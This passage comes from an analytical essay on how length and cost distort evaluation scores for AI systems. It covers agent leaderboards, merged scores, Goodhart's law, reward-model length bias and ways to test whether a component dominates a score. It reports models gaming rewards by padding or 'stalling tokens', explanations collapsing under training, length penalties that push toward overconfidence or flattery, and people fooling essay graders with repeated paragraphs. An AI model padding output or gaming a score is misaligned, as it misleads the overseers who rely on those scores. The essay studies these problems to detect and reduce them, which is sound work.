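Leaving out failed attempts also makes results look cheaper. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on one software task, with their tools connected through either the Model Context Protocol or an ordinary command line. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. The paper averages costs over completed runs only, because an average that mixed the two would describe neither, and reports the money lost to failures separately. Failures took 12.9% of spending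 with the Model Context Protocol and 2.2% with the command line. Including them raises the cost per completed run by about 15% with the protocol and 2% with the command line.

Cost per accepted result can hide tasks that a system will never solve. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, an agent usually solved a task in all three attempts or in none. A system that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40 has the same average success rate as one with a 60% chance of solving each task. Only the second would benefit from retries, so a buyer also needs to know the share of tasks that remain unsolved after retries.

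### Agent evaluations that report cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) argues that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about accuracy, because developers can raise accuracy just by retrying. It cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard leaves out cost, readers can't tell whether a system scored higher because it was better designed or because its developer spent more on running it.

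"AI Agents That Matter" compared three published coding agents with simple strategies on 164 short programming problems. One strategy called the model up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. None of the agents was significantly more accurate than this strategy, but two cost over 50% more and the third cost over 50 times as much.

The same group later built a public leaderboard with accuracy and cost on separate axes. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks had cost about $46,000 by March 2026. The most expensive model tested was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average less than a third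 of the models were on it. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and supporting software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

The results also depended on whether cost was measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks with tokens, but in only one with dollars. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that buyers need dollar figures, because substitutes such as a model's size can mislead. At the time, one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's developer implied that they cost about the same. Dollars are less suitable for researchers who compare designs, because prices change, but publishing token counts as well lets anyone recalculate the cost later.

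Newer benchmarks show how much a buyer can learn when cost is reported separately from accuracy. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% at $0.83, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. All three could be on the cost-accuracy frontier, but 100 attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and yield about one more pass. In runs that used OpenClaw, one of the benchmark's programs for running the models, Astra cost more than Sol and was slightly less accurate. Differences in accuracy this small may be due to chance, so a system's place on the frontier can be as uncertain as its place in a ranking.

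The comparison is clearer in *TreasuryQA Bench*, where Grok cost 14 times as much per attempt as DeepSeek and solved fewer than half as many problems. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most expensive model on the cost-quality frontier, at $7.10 per healthcare attempt and $11.47 per finance attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 cost more and was not on the frontier. However, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, another agent benchmark, lacks comparable detail about the cost of each run.

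### What HuGLEN's merged score conceals

Some recent work still merges the axes. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation*, present a method called HuGLEN for choosing a language model. They tested it on models that explain predictions about signal quality in optical networks to engineers. A judge model, which they selected for its agreement with four human experts, grades each explanation for correctness, scope and usefulness. HuGLEN averages the three grades to get a model's quality q, then calculates

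Q = (q − q_min)/(q_max − q_min)

E = (P_max/P − 1)/(P_max/P_min − 1)

score = 100 × (0.7Q + 0.3E)

P is the number of parameters in the model (the numerical values it learned in training) and serves as a proxy for cost. The smallest model in the comparison gets an efficiency E of 1 and the largest gets 0. Users can change the default weight of 0.7.

A score of 50 could belong to the largest model with a Q of 0.71 or to the smallest with a Q of 0.29. Q also depends on which other models are being compared. If the models' raw quality ranges from 0.90 to 0.95, a difference of 0.01 changes the score by 14 points. Adding a model with a quality of 0.45 reduces that effect to 1.4 points.

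Efficiency points also vary widely across the seven models that Rezaei and colleagues compared, which have from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gets 30 points for efficiency, those with 4 billion get 10.3, the one with 12 billion gets 2.5, and those with 14 billion get 1.9. The score therefore ranks the larger models almost entirely by quality, even though efficiency has a weight of 0.3. The smallest model would score 30 even if its explanations were the worst.

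Gemma3, the 12-billion-parameter model, came first with a score of about 78. But its maximum possible score under the formula is 72.5 when all seven models are compared, even with perfect relative quality. Without the smallest model, the maximum would be 77.1, so the published score may come from a different set of models. A reader could not detect this discrepancy from the score alone.

Parameter count also ignores how much each model writes. Rezaei and colleagues suggest replacing it with measured delay, energy use or monetary cost. That would make the efficiency part of the score more meaningful but would still mix it with quality. They also publish the quality grades and parameter counts, so a reader can separate the two.

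### The case for a single number

A frontier rules out C but doesn't tell a buyer whether to choose A, B or D. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that evaluators should finish the job by putting a price on everything that matters. Their measure is the expected value of

cost + λ_L × delay + λ_E × error + λ_A × abstention

where error and abstention are each 1 if they occur and 0 if they don't. The λs are the amounts that a user would pay to avoid a second of delay, a mistake or a refusal to answer. The best system is the one with the lowest total.

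If only mistakes matter, A costs 1 + 0.7λ_E cents per task, B costs 5 + 0.1λ_E and D costs 20 + 0.06λ_E. A is best when a mistake costs less than 6.7 cents, D is best when it costs more than $3.75, and B is best in between, so C is never best. A buyer therefore needs only a rough idea of what a mistake costs to choose.

This answers much of the objection to merged scores. The total is in dollars, it doesn't change when someone adds another system to the comparison, and anyone who disagrees with a price can replace it. A reader who chooses from a frontier also makes a trade-off, but usually doesn't state it and may pick the most accurate system.

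Finding the right price can still be hard. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis from malpractice payments. They give about $1,000, but their calculation comes to $333, and it leaves out harm that never leads to a claim. D would come out well ahead at either figure.

They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because mistakes tend to cost far more than computation. The *ShellBench* results suggest an exception when models are almost equally accurate. On those figures, Astra would be worth its extra cost over Sol only if a failure cost more than about $83.

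Training algorithms usually need a single number too. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) trained versions of a search system with different penalties for cost. As the penalty rose, the system ran fewer rounds of searches, eventually settling at about one. Answer quality first improved slightly, then steadily declined. Each version was trained on a single number, but comparing the versions on quality and cost separately showed how much quality was lost at higher penalties.

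### The reader's time and the computing bill

Excess length raises the computing bill and wastes the reader's time, but only the bill belongs outside the quality score. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 unnecessary words, or about 1,300 tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, they cost 2.6 cents to generate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute spends four minutes on them, which is worth $2 at $30 an hour. Those wasted minutes are a defect of the answer, whereas the computing bill doesn't measure how good the answer is. Hidden reasoning can add a lot to the bill but takes none of the reader's time except for the wait.

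An evaluator can mark an answer down for padding without counting its price in the score. A fixed deduction per word also penalises necessary words, so it would be better to ask readers whether anything was unnecessary, or to time how long they take to find and check what they need.

Reading time alone can mislead too. Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same draft with two wrong figures. One checks it and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other accepts it after six. The second has saved 28 minutes only if nobody later has to deal with the errors. Lijo therefore reports time and errors separately, along with how much time each error would have to take up to cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, each extra error would have to take up 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. Lijo puts the money spent on computation in another column,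 because the value of a minute depends on whose time it is.

Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without GPT-4, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The tool was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

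A longer answer can save time if the extra text makes it easier to check. Lijo's mathematical model of checking predicts that sources, tests and other aids to verification reduce the number of errors that get through and the total time spent, including time spent fixing errors later. His experiment did not test this. If the prediction is right, a paragraph of precise references could increase the word count and the computing bill while reducing the reader's work.

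## What happens when people and models aim at the score

Most of the evidence so far comes from outputs that were not written to raise the score. That changes once people use a score to decide which essays pass, which version of a model to release or which employees count as productive. People then do whatever raises the score with the least effort, and training pushes a model in the same direction. A remedy that works well on existing outputs may then stop working.

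### How a good proxy goes bad

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose the words in a school essay either carry the argument or pad it out, and the two amounts are unrelated. Among pupils who don't expect length to count, the argument has a standard deviation of 200 words and the padding one of 100. The squared correlation between total length and argument is then

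200²/(200² + 100²) = 0.80

so length is a good proxy. When pupils learn that longer essays get higher marks, some pad heavily while others don't bother, and the standard deviation of padding rises to 600 words. The squared correlation drops to 0.10, although nobody's argument has got any worse. If padding also takes time away from the argument, the correlation can turn negative.

Testing the proxy on new essays won't reveal this problem if their writers also had no reason to pad. Page's successful 1960s check on new essays probably had this limitation.

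Selecting the highest-scoring of several existing outputs does less damage than padding them, which can raise the score without improving quality at all. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs will then be, on average, 3.5 points above the mean on the proxy and 1.8 points above it in quality. Selecting by the proxy therefore still improves quality, but only by about half as much as it raises the score.

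### Effort moves towards what the score counts

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. The worker puts effort t₁ and t₂ into two tasks, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer observes each effort with some random error and pays a salary plus α₁ and α₂ for each measured unit. The worker adds effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

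∂C/∂tᵢ = αᵢ

If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a higher α₁ draws effort away from task 2. When the employer can't measure task 2 at all, α₂ is zero and the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − κB₂)/(1 + rσ²k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and κ is how much effort on task 2 the worker gives up for each unit added to task 1. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error in measuring task 1, and k is a positive number that depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome.

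Let task 1 be writing at length and task 2 be checking facts. If extra length is worth 1, extra checking is worth 3 and κ is 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the best rate for length is negative even though length has some value. Counting words more precisely wouldn't make it positive, because measurement error affects only the size of the rate.

A flat salary may work better than any bonus if the employer needs both tasks done and the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom applied this reasoning to proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

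Training can produce a similar shift in a language model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to explain its reasoning and then give a true-or-false verdict. The reward depended only on the verdict. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless.

### Fooling essay-marking programs

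In 2001 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) published *Stumping E-Rater*, in which Powers, Burstein and colleagues tested whether writing experts could fool e-rater, ETS's essay-marking program. They told the experts in detail how e-rater worked and asked them to write essays that it would mark higher or lower than the essays deserved. Two trained readers also marked each essay. The experts were better at getting marks that were too high than too low. In the best-known attempt, the writer repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times and got a high mark from e-rater but not from the human readers.

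The study shows that e-rater's mark could rise without trained readers judging the essay to be better. It can't show how often real candidates did anything similar, because these writers had inside information and no exam to pass.

Leaving out the word count would not have been enough to stop the repetition. In the later version of e-rater, repeating a flawless 100-word passage 37 times would improve its adjusted error rate from 1/100 to 1/3,700.

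In *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words* (2014), Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the results of a competition among essay-marking programs. The organisers had concluded that the best programs could reproduce human marks. Perelman argued that the data did not support this and that the programs gave length far more weight than human markers did. He analysed ordinary school essays, so he identified a weakness that writers could exploit but did not show anyone exploiting it. He and some students then built a program, BABEL, that produced long, grammatical nonsense, and e-rater gave some of it high marks.

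In ETS's graduate admissions test, a human reader also marked each essay, and ETS brought in another reader when the first disagreed widely with e-rater. That protects against 37 copies of a paragraph, but less well against ordinary padding, since human markers also tend to favour longer essays. In 2012, ETS officials told The New York Times that Perelman's advice for beating the program was too complex for most students, and that anyone who could follow it was showing the kind of thinking the test was meant to reward. This is a fair answer for techniques such as using precise vocabulary, but not for copying. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect BABEL essays, but writers can still look for other ways to trick the program.

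### Training on a reward model

A developer who trains a language model on a reward model applies this kind of pressure automatically, over many thousands of answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the resulting improvement a reward for length alone could reproduce. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of task, first with an ordinary reward model and then with

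reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L was a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the task. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct or even relevant. The win rates below are against the model before either kind of training.

| Task | Mean length before and after ordinary training, in tokens | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Share of the ordinary reward gain found at equal length |
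|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 to 230 | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 to 94 | 63% | 64% | 27% |

The length-only reward reproduced six of the eight percentage points that the ordinary reward gained on web questions, and it gained slightly more than the ordinary reward on the other two tasks. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On web questions the reward barely rose within bands, so nearly all of its overall rise came from longer answers.

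OpenAI models judged the comparisons in place of humans, and they may have favoured length too. But training on the length-only reward changed more than the length of the answers. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced longer answers to web questions than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also did worse on two tasks, with win rates of 53% and 51%, despite producing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition and led the model to lengthen its answers with description.

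The reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in their training data. The longer answer was the preferred one in 56% to 63% of the pairs, depending on the task, but among answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that this evidence, like related work on length-controlled evaluation, comes entirely from chat models, and that nobody had tested whether the same effect inflates quality scores for models that also process images.

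Some developers have rewarded length on purpose. *ToolRL* (2025) added a reward for longer reasoning to a composite reward for correct format and tool use. Reasoning generally grew longer, but performance did not consistently improve and sometimes fell substantially in smaller models. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) used a reward that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, and longer answers above shorter ones within each group. It also reports that models could exploit rewards for length, so putting correctness first does not remove the incentive to pad.

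Newer training methods can still make answers longer even when the reward doesn't explicitly favor length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of the Qwen3-8B model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. An alternative that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Much of the extra length was evidently not needed for a high score.

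The direction of the length bias may also be changing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. DeBERTa, which uses an older kind of language model, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them chose correctly 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. A fixed deduction for length would worsen that model's bias against verbose solutions.

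### What a length penalty can displace

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty can make answers worse as well as shorter. They trained a small Llama model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but it fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

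The mathematics of this kind of training suggests why. Training that penalises departures from the original model would ideally multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of that penalty. If the features of answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the average of each feature shifts by

Cov(feature, R)/β

Subtracting points for length shifts every feature correlated with length. Qualifications take up space, so the penalty can make answers sound more certain. Lamparth and colleagues analysed eight models' responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Pressure to be brief could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not change significantly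 in the training experiment.

One proof shows that no statistic from a fixed set of outputs can distinguish a correction to the reward that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every output. Whether the correction works depends on which model someone trains with the corrected reward, and a fixed set of outputs may reveal nothing about that.

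Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc reward calibration, the correction that raised reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length across AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this tendency was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for shorter or longer answers. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to choose the best of several answers, the results improved for some reward models and got worse for others.

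### Tokenmaxxing

In the first half of 2026, some technology companies treated heavy use of AI as a sign of productivity. Using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a republished New York Times column, says that employees at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal leaderboards of token use. Its sources are two unnamed people familiar with the companies' practices, and both companies declined to comment.

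The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, citing an investigation by The Information, reports that an employee rather than management created Meta's leaderboard. The leaderboard awarded badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard" and has since disappeared. The Week also repeats an estimate that the leading user's 281 billion tokens could have cost "hundreds or thousands of dollars". That seems far too low, since even at 10 cents per million tokens the bill would be $28,100.

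Firmer evidence shows that token use affected how some companies assessed staff. Shopify confirmed that token use was one of its measures of performance, alongside how AI "improves and amplifies" an employee's work. Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. The New York Times column mentions an OpenAI engineer who processed 210 billion tokens in a week, a Claude Code user with a monthly bill above $150,000, and a Swedish engineer who thinks he probably spends more than his salary on Claude. These examples show that very heavy use was possible, but not how common it was or how much of it was waste.

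By July, enthusiasm for tokenmaxxing was fading. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes companies whose costs had risen without a matching increase in productivity. A consultant at Bain & Company said that many large clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. In her example, spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month. The report relies on interviews and executives' statements and includes no productivity measurements.

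The leaderboards measured how much workers used AI, and none of these reports measured the quality of their work, so we can't conclude that quality stayed the same or fell. Agarwal and colleagues found slightly more code changes in weeks when JetBrains engineers used AI more heavily, so some of the additional use may well have produced additional work. But workers who don't pay for their tokens can double their token count by setting agents to work on something useless, and they would then rank higher on the leaderboard.

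Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, defended leaderboards to the New York Times columnist as a cheap way to discover new ways of working. That gives managers a good reason to find out what the heaviest token users are doing, but not to reward them for their token counts.

### A clinical system gets shorter

MDIA is a system of seven connected AI components that answers clinicians' questions. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe how their company, TietAI, changed the system because HealthBench Professional deducts about 1.5 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The company instructed the components that write and check answers to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. It told them to cut material such as introductions and filler, and to keep details such as drug doses, warning signs and possible diagnoses.

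| Version | Mean length in characters | Score with GPT-5.4 as judge | Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instructions | 4,383 | 61.66 | 67.71 |
| After the instructions | 2,789 | 62.72 | 65.85 |

The score rose by 1.06 points with one judge and fell by 1.86 with the other. The Gemini score rose according to a footnote in the paper, but fell according to the paper's tables and discussion. Both changes are smaller than the roughly 2-point standard error of each score, so neither is conclusive.

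Cutting 1,594 characters should have reduced the length deduction by about 4.7 points, but the score with GPT-5.4 as judge rose by only 1.06. Before the deduction, the shorter answers therefore seem to have scored about 3.6 points lower. The drop would be nearer 3 points if answers that had already scored zero could not lose any more. This casts doubt on Cruz and Rey-Blanco's conclusion that the shorter answers kept the important content. They note that the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80 out of 525, but that is little evidence about the answers that lost only some of their points.

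Cruz and Rey-Blanco also report average rubric scores by length:

| Length in characters | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 47 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 68 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 71 |

Above 5,000 characters, they say, the deduction outweighs what the extra text gains. If the scores in the table are from before the deduction, an answer in the middle of the 2,000–3,000 band would score about 66.5 points after it, and one in the middle of the 4,000–5,000 band 63.7. The deduction would then reverse their order and give TietAI a reason to prefer the shorter answers. But the bands contain answers to different questions, so they can't show how shortening a particular answer would change its score.

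Calling this gaming seems too harsh, because the benchmark's designers wanted shorter answers, TietAI openly asked for them, and the instructions tried to protect clinical content. But the gain in score appears to come entirely from a smaller length deduction, and no evidence shows that clinicians found the new answers more useful. The new answers are the intended improvement if the lost rubric points were for things readers didn't need, but they are worse if the points were for warnings or contraindications. Clinicians could settle this by comparing the two versions without knowing which was which. Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend checking the deduction with clinicians, and suggest exempting references and supplementary material that make an answer easier to verify.

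Another medical project found that shorter answers can be better. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, trained models on a set of 29 general criteria, one of which discourages verbosity. A judge model applied the criteria relevant to each request. Final answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model, and scored higher on rubrics that doctors had written separately. In one example, the original model was asked to turn a short description of a child's ear infection into a clinical note, and added examination findings that nobody had reported. The trained model wrote a shorter note without them. Yang and colleagues still warn that brevity doesn't rule out gaming, because a model could learn to use stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers that satisfy the judge.

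### The five remedies under pressure

Treating length as a sign of quality works worst in these cases, because length is easy to add. It would have rewarded the copied paragraphs and the idle agents, and it gave no consistent benefit in *ToolRL*. Length can be useful evidence about an output when its author had no reason to pad it, but once people know about a score, they usually do have a reason.

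Better weights reduce the reward for padding but don't eliminate it. Even if a thousand tokens counted for only as much as 0.02 of accuracy in the invented benchmark, 10,000 tokens of padding would offset a 0.2 drop in accuracy. Weights fitted to old data are no safer, because the relation they rely on may change as soon as people learn what the weights are. A negative weight on length, as in Holmström and Milgrom's example, stops padding but rewards leaving things out.

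Statistical control would have removed much of the benefit of copying paragraphs, and AlpacaEval's correction removed most of the effect of prompting for detail. Statistical control works less well when the corrected score becomes the target. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of the three tasks, and on the third it produced shorter answers that lost to those from ordinary training. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on technical questions, where answers averaged 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. But on web questions, the same method left the reward model barely better than chance at recognising the preferred answer. For MDIA, the correction changed the length as intended, but its effect on quality is unknown. Statistical control would not have helped with the token leaderboards,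 which had no quality score to correct.

A cap at a modest level of use would have helped there, because it would have shown which employees hadn't tried the tools but wouldn't have encouraged anyone to waste tokens. A cap would also have removed any direct reward for the thirty-seventh copy of a paragraph. Gates have some experimental support beyond GDPO. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), rewarding short answers only when they were correct produced shorter and more accurate answers than rewarding them regardless of correctness. Rewarding short wrong answers too weakened the incentive to shorten correct ones. Such a gate requires a way to check correctness. Neither a cap nor a gate on a word count would have helped much in Singhal and colleagues' main experiment, because the preference for length was inside the reward model.

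Keeping length and cost out of the score removes the direct incentive, but output length can still change. The moderation model's explanations collapsed when they received no reward. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reasoning grew rapidly during training even though the judge was given only the final answer. The developers did not consider this reward hacking, but they added a bonus for shorter reasoning because most prompts didn't need so much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related problem, "stalling tokens", in reasoning models whose reward favours many logical steps. A separate column for tokens would make such growth visible, and for MDIA it would show readers how much of a higher score came from shorter answers. It would also have been useful at the technology companies if they had put it next to a measure of the work and nobody had turned it into a ranking.

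## How to test whether one component controls a score

Before choosing a remedy, a designer can test whether length, or any other component, controls a score. The six steps below require a record of each output's task, component values, composite score, token count and cost. Most steps use existing data, but one requires scoring padded answers and another requires new expert ratings.

A useful first step is to score the same outputs twice. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) reran reward models on identical inputs and changed only the batch size, the number of inputs processed at once. This changed 0.2% to 4.3% of the models' choices on one test and 2% to 20% on another. If a plain rerun changes 5% of choices, a 5% change after padding may not be due to the padding.

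### 1. Compare effective importance with nominal weight

The designer calculates each component's effective importance, which is its share of the score's variance. The component's squared correlation with the score is a quick estimate of this share. The designer also includes length, with a nominal weight of zero if the formula leaves it out.

Paruolo and colleagues summarise the comparison in one number. They divide each component's weight and effective importance by those of the component with the largest weight, then take the biggest gap between the two ratios. In the invented benchmark with raw token counts, length has 0.4 times the weight of accuracy but 36 times its effective importance, a gap of 35.6. When all three components are standardised and uncorrelated, the gap is still 0.24 because effective importance depends on the squares of the weights, so 0.24 is a fairer baseline than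 zero for that formula.

The 2008 *Academic Ranking of World Universities* from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a gap of about 0.35, based on the published figures. Academic performance adjusted for size had a weight of 10% and an effective importance of 0.75. Nobel prizes won by staff had a weight of 20% but a slightly lower effective importance of 0.73.

A designer should worry if a count has an effective importance near 1, or if the component that matters most has one near 0. Plotting the data is worth doing before trusting a squared correlation. For the number of articles in citation indexes, one component of the Shanghai ranking, a straight line gives an estimate of 0.63, while curves give estimates from 0.64 to 0.90, depending on how closely they follow the data. A designer cannot tell from any of these figures whether longer outputs deserve their higher scores.

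### 2. Rank the outputs by token count alone

Ranking by tokens and correlating that order with the score is the quickest test for dominance. The table gives six invented systems.

| System | Tokens, in thousands | Composite score | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 52 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 55 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 70 | 9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 74 | 4 |

If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the rank correlation is

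1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The systems rank in the same order by token count and by score, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1.0. Between score and expert rating, the rank differences are −3, 0, −2, 1, −1 and 5. Their squares add up to 40, so the correlation is 1 − 240/210 = −0.14. The difference of 5 comes from System 6, which ranks first by score and last by expert rating.

This pattern should worry a designer, but six systems are too few to prove much. Chance is a poor explanation for the perfect match with tokens, since only one of the 720 possible orders would produce it. But the match doesn't show whether tokens raised the score or systems that scored well for other reasons also wrote more. The correlation of −0.14 is much weaker evidence. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.76, and without System 6 the correlation would be 0.50. Scoring thousands of answers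 from each system wouldn't help much, because there would still be only six systems to compare.

A designer can get more from the same data by comparing individual answers to the same task, which also removes differences in difficulty. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. If a judge also writes the longest answers, its preference for its own answers will look like an effect of length, so the paper's advice to use judges from several model families applies here too. Longer answers may also rank higher because they are better, so this comparison can't establish bias either.

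Some scores pass this test easily. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between a judge model's scores and answer length was at most 0.15 for each model tested. The top-scoring answers were shorter than those one grade below, and GPT-5 gained nothing from writing two to four times as much as the other models.

If the systems have different prices, the designer should repeat the ranking with cost in dollars, since the order can change.

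### 3. Pad and compress the same answers

The most direct way to measure how length affects the score is to change an answer's length while keeping its content. The designer makes a longer and a shorter version of each answer, rescores all three, and records the average change in score.

It is best to calculate the results both with and without the length term, because padding automatically raises the score when the term is included. If padding still raises the score without the term, the increase must come from the other components, usually because a judge model rates longer text higher.

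The simplest way to pad an answer is to append repeated sentences, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does. This requires no knowledge of the language. The repetition makes the answer strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. But repetition is easy to notice. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 marked down answers repeated three times, yet it preferred a redundant answer that people disliked. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses subtler padding, instructing a language model to add relevant but redundant sentences without changing the style.

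*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared 50 answers with versions expanded to about 2.8 times their length. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer version minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
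| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity may be due to chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance.

Soumik also cut off the ends of 25 answers. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. This is useful evidence that Claude and GPT-4o detect missing content, because they did not favor longer answers in the padding test. It proves little about Llama and the Gemini models, since a program that always picked the answer with more words would have scored 100%. A better test for those models would compare a short, complete answer with a padded one that leaves out an important fact.

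Padded answers need to keep the original formatting, because formatting can also affect the score. When the content was identical, Soumik's judges preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76. To check whether the formatted versions were easier to read, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A designer can check padded answers in a similar way. If readers also prefer the longer versions, the extra text may not be padding.

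The shorter versions also need a check, because compression can remove an important qualification. Someone should list the facts in each answer before and after it is shortened. Even if every version is perfect, this step measures the effect of artificial padding, while a model that writes more on its own may also include more content.

### 4. Compare outputs of equal length

If the outputs already exist and nobody can rewrite them, the designer can compare those of similar length or estimate what would happen at equal length. For pairs of outputs, the estimate comes from a regression:

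log-odds of choosing the right output = β₀ + β₁Δ

Here Δ is the length of the correct output minus the length of the incorrect one. When the lengths are equal, the second term is zero, so the intercept β₀ gives the accuracy at equal length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval computes its win rates similarly. A large β₁ or a large gap between raw and equal-length accuracy is a warning sign that length controls the score.

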